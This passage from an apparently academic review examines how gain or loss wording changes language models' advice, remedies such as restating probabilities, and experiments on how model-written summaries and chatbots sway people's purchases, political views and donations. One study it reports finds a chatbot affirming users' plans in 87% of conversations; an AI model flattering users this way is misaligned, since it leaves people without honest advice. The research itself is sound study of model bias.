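However, the gain and loss versions in this study differ in their outcomes, not just their wording. In one question, the gain version offers a choice between winning $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of winning $5,000. The loss version offers a choice between losing $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of losing $5,000. Someone who wins $3,500 is better off than someone who loses it, so description invariance does not require any particular relation between the answers to the two versions.

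Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. This is correct for someone who cares only about the average outcome, because the gamble's average gain of $4,000 is better than a certain gain of $3,500, and its average loss of $4,000 is worse than a certain loss of $3,500. But a cautious person could sensibly choose the certain amount both times. Expected utility theory allows this, yet that person would get the lowest possible consistency score on the question. The study shows that reasoning models calculate averages reliably for both gains and losses, but not that they ignore valence when the facts stay the same.

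This helps to explain how GPT-5, also a reasoning model, could change its recommendation in a third of the advice pairs. Anyone who wants the highest average outcome can choose between the gambles by multiplying. That isn't possible when the question is whether to invest in a friend's startup with a 60% chance of a positive outcome, because the prompt doesn't say how much the investor could gain or lose. The model has to judge how high a chance is good enough, and when to give a definite answer instead of "uncertain". Wording can more easily influence these judgments than a calculation. The gambles also offered no "uncertain" option, and 98% of the changes that Zhang and colleagues found involved that answer.

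Two models that appear in more than one study support this explanation, because each was steady on one task and sensitive to wording on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the consistent reasoning models in the gambles, but changed its recommendation in 32.6% of the advice pairs. GPT-5.1 chose gambles almost exactly as someone maximising the average payoff would, but its answers were less consistent when Yun and colleagues reversed their medical questions. GPT-5 was tested only on advice, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat its questions, so its level of chance variation is unknown. That variation would have to be far above the 7% they measured in other models to account for the whole result.

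Reasoning may still reduce sensitivity in some tasks. In the voting study, when models showed a reasoning step, they chose B in 0.3% of trials with the individual version and 25.4% with the group version, a gap of 25 points. When they showed no reasoning step, they chose B in 5.4% and 81.1% of trials, a gap of 76 points. A model that reasons may work out the unstated fact that A is always safe. But Wang and Zhang did not randomly assign which models reasoned, so the smaller gap may reflect differences between models instead.

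Newer models are not consistently steadier. In the advice test, GPT-5 changed its recommendation slightly more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, though about half as often as GPT-4o-mini. In choices between a sure option and a gamble, GPT-4.1 had a larger gap without cards than the older GPT-4o. The newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each changed their recommendation in about 23% of advice pairs. Chandramouli and Gernand used a later model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to write their paraphrases but did not test it. The results vary so much, even between models from one company, that these rates are a poor guide to how a later model would behave.

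### Putting probabilities in a standard form

Rewriting the user's question before the model saw it was the most effective remedy in the advice test. Zhang and colleagues replaced the sentence about probability with one that gave both figures, such as a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. The category-change rate fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the difference in risk scores disappeared.

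The remedy replaced both the gain and the loss wording with this sentence, which puts the good outcome first. The rest of each prompt already matched, so the two prompts in a pair became identical. The remaining 6.7% therefore measures how often the models gave different answers to the same prompt, and it is close to the 7.1% the researchers measured by repeating questions. The remedy removed the difference in wording without changing how sensitive the models were to wording.

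A company could still have software restate every probability in a standard form before its model gives advice, so that users who describe the same chance differently get the same answer. In the experiment, though, the researchers already knew where the probability was and what its complement meant. Real users write "most people seem to do fine" or give figures for several outcomes at once, and software would have to interpret these correctly. The choice of standard form could also bias the advice, even if the advice is consistent. For example, a model might be more cautious if the 40% came first.

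To test whether complete information makes a model less sensitive to framing, researchers would have to compare two complete descriptions that still differ in valence, as DeKay did with people. The standard form does not provide two such descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving the user's wording alone and instructing the model to identify both probabilities and base its recommendation on them and the facts, whatever the phrasing. This reduced the category-change rate to 22.8%, about a third lower than without the instruction. Loss wording still raised the risk score, but by less than half as much as before. Because the prompts still differed, this result is better evidence that an instruction can make a model correct for wording, though only partly.

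### Making the model consider the opposite wording

A more elaborate approach makes the model reword the question itself. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, developed it to reduce social bias. The method has several steps:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite valence.
3. It compares the two versions and writes a short guideline for answering both fairly and consistently.
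4. It revises its first answer using the guideline.

The researchers tested this remedy on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One test, BBQ, describes two people from different social groups and asks which of them fits a favourable or unfavourable description. The story deliberately leaves out the information needed to decide, so the correct answer is "unknown". Without the remedy, bias averaged about twice as high on unfavourable questions as on favourable ones. The remedy reduced the difference in bias between the two kinds of question by 92% on average, and overall bias by 93%.

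Most of the full method's benefit may come from having the model reconsider its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions about disability, the difference between the two kinds of question was about 12 points with no remedy. Asking the model to revise its answer reduced the difference to 2 points, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. On questions about gender, revision alone made the difference slightly larger, and the full method reduced it only from 3.9 to 2.5 points.

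The results on BBQ may not carry over to advice. A model that learns to answer "unknown" more often will do well on questions where "unknown" is always correct, and will show no bias under either wording. An adviser that always answered "uncertain" would have a category-change rate of zero, but it would be useless. A test of DeFrame on advice would need to report how often the model still recommends an option, and whether it does so when the facts clearly favour one. DeFrame also takes four model calls per question, which makes it slower and more expensive than restating a probability.

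### Changing the model's internal states

The *Framing Matters* benchmark contains about 24,000 dilemmas about morality, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal obligations. The researchers reworded them to stress particular values, emphasise short-term or long-term consequences, or make one option more vivid. Models switched decisions 28.6% of the time on average across these changes. The paper also proposes a remedy that works inside the model.

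Wording that stressed a value had the strongest effect. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it changed 36–47% of decisions, compared with 18–22% for ordinary paraphrases. But unlike "90 live" and "10 die", these versions are not equivalent. One example describes the same online post as unsafe for people in one version and as a contested idea that opens a debate in another. Each description adds a judgment about the post, so a model that changes its decision may be responding to new information.

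The researchers first tried existing remedies, including instructions in the prompt and adjustments to the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it. None reduced the switching substantially, and some increased it. Their own method, VALIGN, gives the model a stable set of values to base its decision on, pushes its internal states in the direction associated with those values, and removes the part of those states that responds to time emphasis and vividness. They report that VALIGN reduced switching for all three kinds of wording and in every model they tested.

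VALIGN targets values, time and vividness, so its success there does not show that it would stop a model from treating a 40% chance of failure differently from a 60% chance of success. It also requires access to the model's internal states, so the model's developer and anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it, but a company that uses a model only through a provider's interface cannot. Such a company can restate probabilities or add instructions, but would need to test both on its own questions, since instructions helped in the advice test and failed in this one.

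## How far a model's wording changes what users decide

People who read a model's text or talk with a model often move towards the side it favours. In one experiment, political views shifted by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. In another, how often people chose a product changed by 32 percentage points. A researcher can attribute such a change to valence only if both groups got the same facts and the same recommendation. None of these experiments varied only valence, and most varied which facts or arguments people saw. They therefore show that a model's text can influence decisions, but not how much of the influence comes from valence.

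### The experiment on buying decisions

Alessa and colleagues found the largest effect. In their experiment, 70 people chose products about 84% of the time after reading a model's summary of a review and about 52% of the time after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the summary, though all the choices were hypothetical.

Alessa and colleagues write in the abstract of the published paper that people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading the summary. The increase was from 52% to 84%, which is 32 percentage points and makes a purchase about 62% more likely.

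Accounts differ on what the participants were choosing. UC San Diego reports that they said whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. According to ScienceBlog, they chose between two manufacturers' versions of a product, such as an electric kettle, and a model had made only one version's review more positive. ScienceBlog's version would explain the 52%, because people with no reason to prefer either kettle would pick each about half the time. But the 84% would then show how often people chose a product over its rival, rather than how often they would buy it. Someone who has to pick one of two kettles may be easier to sway than someone who can choose to buy neither.

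The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which implies about 660 choices, or nine or ten per person. The test treats those choices as independent, although one person's choices tend to resemble each other. But even if each person counted as a single observation, with half reading each kind of text, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 to 53 points.

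The two groups also had different facts, because the summaries left out some of the reviewers' complaints. The researchers could have separated the effect of these omissions from that of the tone by adding a third version that kept the summary's positive tone but restored the complaints.

### From extreme summaries to ordinary ones

Because the researchers picked extreme summaries, the 32-point gap does not apply to summaries in general. In their wider sample, about 26% of summaries had a different sentiment label from the source. If all of those had the full effect on buyers and the rest had none, the average effect would be

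0.26 × 32 ≈ 8 points.

Even 8 points is probably too high for product reviews. Only about 4% of each model's review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive, which is the change Alessa and colleagues later tested on people. If we count only the effect of those summaries, the average effect across all summaries is 0.04 × 32, or about 1.3 points.

Many other summaries made a review less positive, which would presumably make people less likely to buy. Suppose each change to a more positive label raises purchases by 32 points and each change to a more negative one lowers them by the same amount. GPT-3.5-turbo made reviews more positive about as often as it made them more negative, so its effects would almost cancel out. For Phi-3-mini, negative changes exceeded positive ones by about 13% of all summaries, so its summaries would reduce purchases by about 4 points on average.

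The summaries could do harm even if their average effect were near zero, because customers could buy more of the bad headlamps and fewer of the good ones while the shop's total sales stayed the same.

These calculations also assume that a summary has no effect unless its label changes. But a summary can leave out a serious complaint and still get the same label as the review, so the true average could be higher than calculated. One of the paper's peer reviewers asked how much alteration it takes to affect people's decisions. Alessa and colleagues agreed that the question was important and replied that their results do not show how often such a change in behaviour would occur. To find out, a researcher would have to test a random sample of summaries instead of the most extreme ones.

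### Chatbots that argue for one side

Talking with a chatbot is closer to how people ask for advice than reading a fixed summary is, but it makes the facts harder to control. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, talk with a version of GPT-3.5-turbo instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The participants did not know that the chatbot might be biased.

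In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between four areas. They proposed a budget, got feedback from a chatbot, discussed it and then submitted a final version. The table shows how many percentage points of the total budget people moved to or from each area after talking with a chatbot from the other side.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
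|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Each group moved about 8% of the budget towards the areas the chatbot favoured, measured from before the conversation to after it. People who talked with the neutral chatbot also changed their budgets. Four of the eight changes differed significantly from the changes in the neutral group.

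The three chatbots in Fisher and colleagues' study stressed different considerations. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about fairness and vulnerable residents. This is emphasis framing rather than the same facts in different wordings. Fisher and colleagues also had a model label the conversations and found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the chatbots used, such as repetition or appeals to authority. Almost half of the participants (48%) asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so many of them may simply have followed a recommendation.

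In the other task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The biased chatbots' effects differed significantly from the neutral one's in five of eight comparisons. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot increased support no more than the neutral one did. The neutral chatbot also moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position, which left less room for a difference.

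In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues tried to hold the facts constant. Participants rated on an eight-point scale whether the United States should spend less or more on defence, talked with one of three chatbots, and then answered the same question again.

| Chatbot | People analysed | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for lower spending | 99 | −0.44 |
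| Neutral | 122 | −0.25 |
| Argued for higher spending | 115 | +0.18 |

The chatbot that argued for higher spending moved people 0.43 points further up the scale than the neutral one did (d of about 0.39). The effect of the chatbot that argued for lower spending did not differ significantly from that of the neutral one (p = 0.41), because people also lowered their ratings after the neutral conversation.

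Wise and colleagues describe the study as a test of framing alone because all three chatbots gave the same accurate facts. However, they told two of the chatbots to convince the user "persuasively" and told the neutral one to avoid persuading anyone, so the experiment compares chatbots that argue for a position with one that does not. They describe one appeal as pacifist and the other as fiscally conservative, but the printed instructions tell both persuasive chatbots to use fiscal conservatism, one to argue for lower deficits and the other to argue against excessive cuts.

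The loss of participants may also have affected the result. Wise and colleagues recruited 514 people and excluded 178 who had connection errors, sent too few messages or left the questionnaire unfinished. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each chatbot, the one that argued for lower spending lost about 42% of its users, compared with 29% for the neutral one and 33% for the one that argued for higher spending. People who dislike being lectured about defence cuts may be more likely to leave that conversation. The remaining groups would then differ in their opinions even if no chatbot had changed anyone's mind.

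### One-sided summaries alongside the full facts

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results on each page, four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries only contained information already in the results, so every group had access to the same facts.

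The table compares people who saw a summary with those who saw only the results. Both outcomes use six-point scales, and the figures in brackets are values of d.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad people thought the product was | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (0.27) |
| How likely they were to use it | +0.15 (0.09, not significant) | −0.35 (0.21) |

If people's intentions were split about evenly, the two effects on intentions would correspond to about 4 and 10 percentage points. The summary of benefits changed attitudes more than intentions, as favourable food labels did in earlier research. The summary of harms shifted views on policy, such as whether to restrict the sale of raw milk (d = 0.23), but the summary of benefits did not detectably shift them (d = 0.04).

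This is still emphasis framing, because the two summaries gave different information. Readers cannot infer the harm raw milk can do from the claim that it helps some people digest lactose. Although the missing side was elsewhere on the page, some people may have read only the summary. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in reading time between people who saw a summary and those who did not, but reading time does not show which parts people read. The experiment still suggests that a one-sided summary can influence people even when the other side is a few lines away.

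The summary's position mattered less than its presence. Moving the summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top made attitudes more negative (d = 0.17) but did not detectably change intentions. Participants could not click the results and had not chosen the topic, so people searching for an answer they needed might look further.

Model text written without instructions to take a side had a much smaller effect in a study of historical accounts. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people read short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. People who read GPT-4o's account averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale from extremely conservative to extremely liberal, while those who read Wikipedia's averaged 3.47.

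The accounts were accurate but differed in tone and emphasis as well as framing, so this experiment did not isolate valence either. It measured opinions on matters such as strikes and school curricula, not decisions. The researchers also chose little-known events. Karell said they would probably have found no effect with famous events such as the September 11 attacks, about which many people already have firm opinions.

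A difference of 0.10 points is only 2.5% of the scale's range, but it is still useful evidence because the researchers did not select the text for being extreme. They used what a model wrote when asked a plain question. The 32-point change in buying decisions came from a selection of summaries that had misrepresented their sources.

### Advice that changed decisions little or not at all

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that advice from a chatbot made no detectable difference to a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About 150 of the 572 people in the sample acted as advisers, so the comparison of donations includes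 only a little over 420.

People donated an average of £25.80 after talking with the chatbot, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that advice has no effect. The 95% interval for the difference between the chatbot and no advice runs from about £10 less with the chatbot to £1 more, so the chatbot could have reduced donations by as much as a third.

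The chatbot also gave people little reason to change their minds. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. When the researchers asked the model how it would divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. A chatbot that had argued for its own answer might have had more influence, so the result does not show that users would resist one that consistently favoured one option.

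The same experiment shows why a tester should not use people's opinions of an answer to measure its influence. Participants rated the chatbot's advice as much more convincing than the human advice (d = 0.91) and the chatbot as more trustworthy (d = 0.92), but the amounts they donated did not differ significantly.

A chatbot's recommendation affected choices about pensions, but adding an explanation made no detectable difference. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension balance between 11 products, with a bonus that depended on how the investments performed. An AI system then recommended either a risky or a cautious portfolio, and participants could revise their choice. Half of them also saw a short paragraph explaining how the recommendation balanced higher returns against stability.

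About 37% of the difference between the risky and the cautious recommendation carried over into people's final portfolios. Of the participants, 81% revised their choice, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance to it. Multiplying these figures gives about 38%, close to the measured average. Choi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the explanation changed the average portfolio or how closely people followed the advice.

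The comparison with and without an explanation keeps the recommendation the same, as a test of valence should. However, it adds text instead of rewording it, and the explanation described both the rewards and the risks. An explanation that called the same portfolio "likely to grow" or "likely to lose value in some years" might have had a different effect. Still, the result suggests that a study of valence has to keep the recommendation the same, because even a small difference in the recommendation could outweigh an effect of wording.

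Advice from a model can also make people less biased. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US four decision scenarios designed to elicit well-known biases, such as giving too much weight to money already spent. One group had no AI advice, and the others could click for it, saw it by default or saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The team found that AI could reduce bias, but the effect depended on the AI's design and the type of bias. None of the scenarios tested valence framing.

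Models playing the part of users may be a poor substitute for people in such studies. *AI–AI bias* reports that language models consistently preferred items described by other models over items described by people. In preliminary tests, people's preferences between the same kinds of description were weaker and did not always go in the same direction. A model playing a customer may therefore choose the product with the more appealing description when real customers would not.

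### Whether users discount slanted advice

The evidence that people make allowances for a slant they notice is weak, so a warning may not be enough to protect them. In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of participants who talked with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but its effect on them did not differ significantly from its effect on the others. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They also asked about bias only after the conversation, so people who disagreed with the chatbot may have been more likely to call it biased.

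Knowing more about AI may slightly reduce how much a model sways people. Among Democrats discussing topics that conservatives usually support, those who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their views less. The corresponding differences in the budget task were at best marginal. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the result could also reflect confidence or education.

Wise and colleagues report that some people moved away from the chatbot's position, an effect known as backfire. They counted 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked with the chatbot arguing for lower defence spending as favouring an increase, compared with nine of the 35 who talked with the neutral chatbot. A difference of three people could easily be chance. Among liberals, 11% moved towards lower spending after the chatbot argued for higher spending, compared with 13% after the neutral conversation.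 They also report that over half of the liberals resisted the chatbot that argued for higher spending, because 52% did not change their preference. However, 74% did not change theirs after talking with the neutral chatbot.

The history experiment offers somewhat better evidence of resistance. According to Dolan, accounts with a conservative slant mainly influenced conservative readers, while accounts with a liberal slant influenced liberals, moderates and conservatives. Trust in AI may matter too, as Xu and colleagues found that one-sided summaries generally had more effect on people who trusted AI more. They also found that summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic. They did not randomly assign trust or knowledge, and participants rated their familiarity with the topic after reading the page.

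Findings about political slant may not apply to valence framing. A reader can recognise that a chatbot is arguing for defence cuts, but "10 of 100 patients die" contains no argument. To correct for the framing, a reader would have to notice that the answer gives only the number who die and then work out how many survive.

### An experiment that would isolate valence

A researcher could use a small gamble to measure how a model's wording changes what users decide. Each participant would receive £5 and could either keep it or exchange it for a ticket that pays £10 or nothing. Before deciding, the participant would read one of three randomly assigned versions of a chatbot's answer to "Should I buy the ticket?"

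| Version | What the answer says about the ticket |
|---|---|
| Gain wording | Of 100 tickets, 60 win £10. |
| Loss wording | Of 100 tickets, 40 do not win £10. |
| Both sides | Of 100 tickets, 60 win £10 and 40 do not. |

The answers would otherwise be identical, including the price of the ticket. A ticket pays £6 on average, so some people would want to buy one and others would find it too risky. The researcher would pay participants according to their choices and count how many people in each group buy the ticket. Half of the people who see both sides should read about the losing tickets first, in case the order matters.

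The version with both sides shows which one-sided wording is responsible for an effect. Suppose 60% of people buy the ticket after gain wording and 45% after loss wording. If 59% buy it after reading both sides, the loss wording is lowering purchases, whereas 46% would mean the gain wording is raising them. Without this version, the researcher would know only that the two groups differ by 15 points. A chatbot meant to be neutral is a less useful comparison, because the neutral chatbots in the political experiments also changed people's opinions.

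The researcher should run the experiment both with no recommendation and with the same recommendation in every answer. Valence might matter when people have only the figures, but not when the chatbot has also told them what to choose. The researcher could also tell participants in half of the cases that a coin toss decided how to word the figures. If the effect is smaller in those cases, people had probably been treating the chatbot's choice of words as a hint.

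Before the experiment, independent readers should check that the versions state the same facts. After making their choice, participants should also say how many of 100 tickets win, since some will misread "do not win". The experiment should also include many decisions besides the one about the ticket.

Fixed answers give the researcher the most control, but real users can ask follow-up questions. In a second experiment, participants could talk freely with a chatbot that uses the assigned wording the first time it mentions each figure. Software would check each reply for changes in the facts or the recommendation before the participant saw it. If someone who has read the gain wording asks how many tickets lose, the chatbot should answer honestly. That participant then knows both the gain and the loss figures, as would happen in ordinary use. If the effect of valence is 10 points with fixed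 answers but only 3 in conversation, users' questions are probably removing much of it.

The researcher has to count every participant in the group they were assigned to, even those who asked for the other side or sent only one message. People who ask more questions may be more cautious to begin with, so leaving them out would make the groups different. For the same reason, the researcher should report how many people left each group and try to record the final decisions of those who ended the conversation early.

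Choices about a £5 gamble are weak evidence of how people decide about surgery. To study medical decisions, clinics could randomly assign patients different accurate wordings of the same information about, say, a vaccine, and count how many get vaccinated. Public services already run trials on a large enough scale. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) reports a trial in which the French employment service randomly assigned support to 52,465 job seekers. Some messages suggested other occupations and others encouraged people to search harder and aim for better pay, so the trial tested content rather than wording. It still shows why researchers should follow people to the final outcome. Among job seekers who were not overly pessimistic, suggesting other occupations raised applications to advertised jobs by 11% but did not measurably improve their chances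 of finding work.

To estimate how much a particular model sways its users, the researcher would combine these results with a measurement of how often the model uses each wording. Suppose it gives only the favourable side in 30% of its answers, only the unfavourable side in 10%, and both in the rest. If gain wording raises purchases by 6 points compared with giving both sides, and loss wording lowers them by 4, the average effect is

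0.30 × 6 − 0.10 × 4 = 1.4 points.

The calculation is valid only if the researcher measures the model's wording and the effect of wording on people with the same kinds of question. For example, combining the wording a model uses for medical questions with the effect of wording on people buying lottery tickets would be wrong.

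## Whether neutral framing is a coherent target

Asking a developer to make a model's slanted wording neutral is ambiguous, because "neutral" can mean at least six things, and an answer that fits one definition may fail another. There is also an argument that no wording can be neutral.

### The case against a neutral wording

A surgeon who describes an operation's risk with a single number has to give either the survival rate or the death rate. Sher and McKenzie point out that every statement has endless logical equivalents. A cup can be a quarter full, three-quarters empty, or twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full. None of these descriptions is a neutral baseline for the others. A chart of 100 small figures shows survivors and deaths together, but its designer still has to pick colours. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues warn in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in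 Patient Decision Aids* (2021) that colours can bias readers too, partly because red means different things in different cultures.

Ordinary words also carry valence, sometimes subtly. In examples Kühberger takes from the psychologists Moxey and Sanford, "a few passengers were killed" leads naturally to "which is a terrible thing", while "few passengers were killed" leads to "which is a good thing". A writer could avoid such words by saying that "the endpoint occurred in 10 of 100 cases", but the patient needs to know that the endpoint is death. Much of what makes "10 die" unpleasant is the fact itself. An accurate account of a dangerous operation should sound worse than an accurate account of a safe one, so a neutral answer can't be one that scores zero for sentiment.

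A speaker's choice of wording can hint at what they think, an effect called information leakage. Kühberger describes a scheme by Sher and McKenzie in which two descriptions are fully equivalent only if the speaker has no stake in which one is used, for instance because they pick one at random. People rarely choose their wording that way. A model could choose at random and tell the user so, so that the wording is no longer a hint. But a patient deciding on a treatment would still read only about survivors or only about deaths.

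Readers bring expectations to even a perfectly balanced sentence. Kühberger reports an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a guaranteed four pellets and an equal chance of two or six. The birds showed a framing effect much like people's, although nobody had described the options to them. Similarly, a patient may take "90 survive and 10 die" as bad news after expecting an operation to be almost free of risk, or as good news after expecting to die.

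These arguments show that every sentence influences someone, but not that all sentences are equally slanted. "Fortunately, 90 survive" adds an opinion that "90 survive and 10 die" leaves out, and a developer can remove that opinion without finding a perfectly neutral wording.

### Six definitions applied to one question

Suppose a patient with lung cancer asks a model whether to have surgery or radiation, and pastes in a leaflet from a surgical clinic. The leaflet gives the figures from the 1982 study, but only as numbers of survivors. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through treatment and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through treatment and 22 are alive after five years. The table shows what each definition of neutrality would require of the model's answer.

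| Definition of "neutral" | What the answer has to do | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| State both sides | Give the survivors and the deaths for every figure | Share of figures that come with both parts |
| Match the source | Sound as favourable to each treatment as the leaflet does | Difference between the leaflet's valence score and the answer's |
| Treat all options alike | Describe both treatments by the same outcome, over the same periods and in the same detail | Difference between the two treatments' scores |
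| Use one standard format | Follow a fixed template, such as deaths per 100 people within five years | Share of figures that fit the template |
| Produce the fully informed choice | Lead patients to choose as they would if they understood everything relevant | Difference in choices between readers of the answer and people who have been thoroughly informed |
| Give the same advice under either wording | Recommend the same treatment whether the patient writes about survivors or deaths | Category-change rate and signed shift, alongside same-wording disagreement |

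### Stating both sides

In *Evaluating framing effects*, the political scientist James Druckman (2001) gave people the disease problem in terms of survival, mortality, or both. The two one-sided versions reproduced the original framing effect at about its original size. Druckman proposed using the group that saw both as a baseline for "unadulterated preferences", meaning preferences unaffected by any particular frame.

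According to Kühberger, the sure option in that third version read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger adds that the cause is unclear, because the sentence includes both words and both numbers. Separately, testing one both-sided wording on one group does not show that another both-sided wording would give the same result. In DeKay's larger experiment, two complete descriptions led to gambling rates about 10 points apart. Either could serve as Druckman's baseline, so researchers know the "unadulterated" preference only to within about 10 points.

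A writer who states both sides must still decide which side comes first and which outcomes to include. An answer could give survivors and deaths for every figure and never mention the weeks of pain after surgery. Length is also a problem, because with two treatments and three points in time (the end of treatment, one year and five years), the patient would get 12 numbers instead of six. Bonner and colleagues advise writers to do the arithmetic for their readers, which favours giving both numbers, but they also advise against overloading readers with information.

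Despite these limits, this definition deals with the largest known cause of the framing effect in the disease problem, which is that each version leaves out half of the outcome. It is also easy to check, because a program can find each figure and look for its complement, although a person would have to judge whether the answer covers the outcomes that matter.

### Matching the source

A summary or translation should not make a text sound better or worse than it is, so a tester can reasonably compare its valence with the source's. But the clinic's leaflet mentions only survivors, and an answer that did the same would match it while giving the patient the clinic's slant from a second, apparently independent adviser. Another patient, with a leaflet from a radiation clinic, might read about deaths instead. If a patient asks without a leaflet, there is no source to match.

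The case for matching the source's wording is stronger when that wording carries information. A surgeon who writes to a patient about "a 10% chance of dying" may mean it as a warning. If a model rewrote the letter to give the chances of death and survival neutrally, the patient could miss the warning. Sher and McKenzie's argument implies that a listener may reasonably use such hints, so removing them is not always an improvement. A model could avoid the conflict by first reporting what the letter says, in the letter's own terms, and then giving both figures. The tester would then have to score the two parts separately.

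### Treating all options alike

An answer that counts survivors for surgery and deaths for radiation favours surgery. Reporting survival for both treatments, or deaths for both, removes that bias but does not settle which of the two to report. In the 1982 study, each participant read either survival figures for both treatments or mortality figures for both, and the wording still changed how many people preferred radiation. An answer can therefore score zero on the difference in framing between options and still influence which one readers choose.

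Arithmetic may contribute to this. After five years, surgery has 55% more survivors than radiation (34 against 22) but only 15% fewer deaths (66 against 78), so its long-term advantage looks larger when the results are given as survivors. At the end of treatment, radiation has 100 survivors to surgery's 90, or no deaths to surgery's 10, and it looks safer when the results are given as deaths.

The definition also depends on which options are listed. If the patient could decline both treatments, an answer that covers surgery and radiation in equal detail still leaves out a choice. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, discuss whether every aid should include doing nothing. They suggest explaining its consequences even where presenting it as a reasonable option would be misleading.

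### Using one standard format

There is good evidence that fixed formats help people understand risk. Bonner and colleagues recommend giving the chance of an event as a frequency or a percentage over a stated period, with the same denominator throughout, because people find it easier to compare 1 in 100 with 2 in 100 than with 1 in 50. They also recommend saying who the figure applies to. A patient told that an antidepressant brings a 30–50% chance of sexual problems might expect problems in 30% of their own sexual encounters, when the figure means that 30–50% of people who take the drug have such problems.

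But a format can be standard without being neutral. Bonner and colleagues advise against writing "1 in x" because it makes risks seem slightly larger. Some experiments also suggest that frequencies make a risk seem larger than the equivalent percentage does, especially to people less skilled with numbers. The template also has to name an outcome. Zhang and colleagues tested a "neutral" condition that gave the probability without words suggesting a gain or a loss, but it was still the probability of the favourable outcome, so they treated comparisons with it as secondary. Even their standard form, which gave both outcomes, always began with the favourable one.

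A fixed template can stop the choice of frame from leaking information. If a model always counts deaths, and its users know this, they can't infer anything about a surgery from the model's mention of deaths. A new user wouldn't know the rule, so a developer could add a note explaining it, or include the usual death rate for similar operations so that users don't have to guess it.

However, adding such a comparison also influences choices. Bonner and colleagues describe a study in which women told that their breast cancer risk was above average were more inclined to choose treatment than women told that the same risk was below average. Whether this is bias depends on whether a patient should care how other people fare. A comparison can help someone who doesn't know whether 10 deaths in 100 is high for surgery, but it can distract someone who only needs to weigh those deaths against the alternative.

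### Producing the fully informed choice

Under this definition, an answer's neutrality depends on how it affects people's choices rather than how it is worded. A researcher could give some patients the model's answer and others a long consultation that states every figure in both its positive and negative form and leaves time for questions, then compare the share of each group that chooses surgery. The answer would count as neutral if the difference fell within an equivalence margin set in advance.

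An answer can lead people to choose an option at the same rate as well-informed people while misinforming them. Suppose 70% of thoroughly informed patients choose surgery, compared with 50% of people who see only the bare figures. An answer that exaggerated the benefits of surgery could raise the 50% to 70% and pass a test that compares only these rates. It could also reach 70% by persuading people whose values don't favour surgery. The researcher should therefore test what people understood, and check whether each person's choice fits what they said they valued.

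A deeper problem is that the long consultation also has to be worded somehow. If two complete and accurate consultations led to different choices, the researcher would have two benchmarks. Some patients may also have no preference for the consultation to uncover. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that people must construct their preferences at least some of the time, and that this isn't irrational if they do it reasonably. The definition works best for patients with clear priorities, whose choices hardly depend on the consultation's wording, and worst for patients who are torn, who are the most likely to be swayed by wording.

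### Giving the same advice under either wording

Consistency is the easiest of the six to test with a model, but it says nothing about how the model words its answers. Imagine a model that handles every question in three steps:

1. It converts whatever the patient wrote into the number of survivors per 100.
2. It chooses a recommendation based on that number and on the patient's stated wishes.
3. It writes its answer in terms of survivors.

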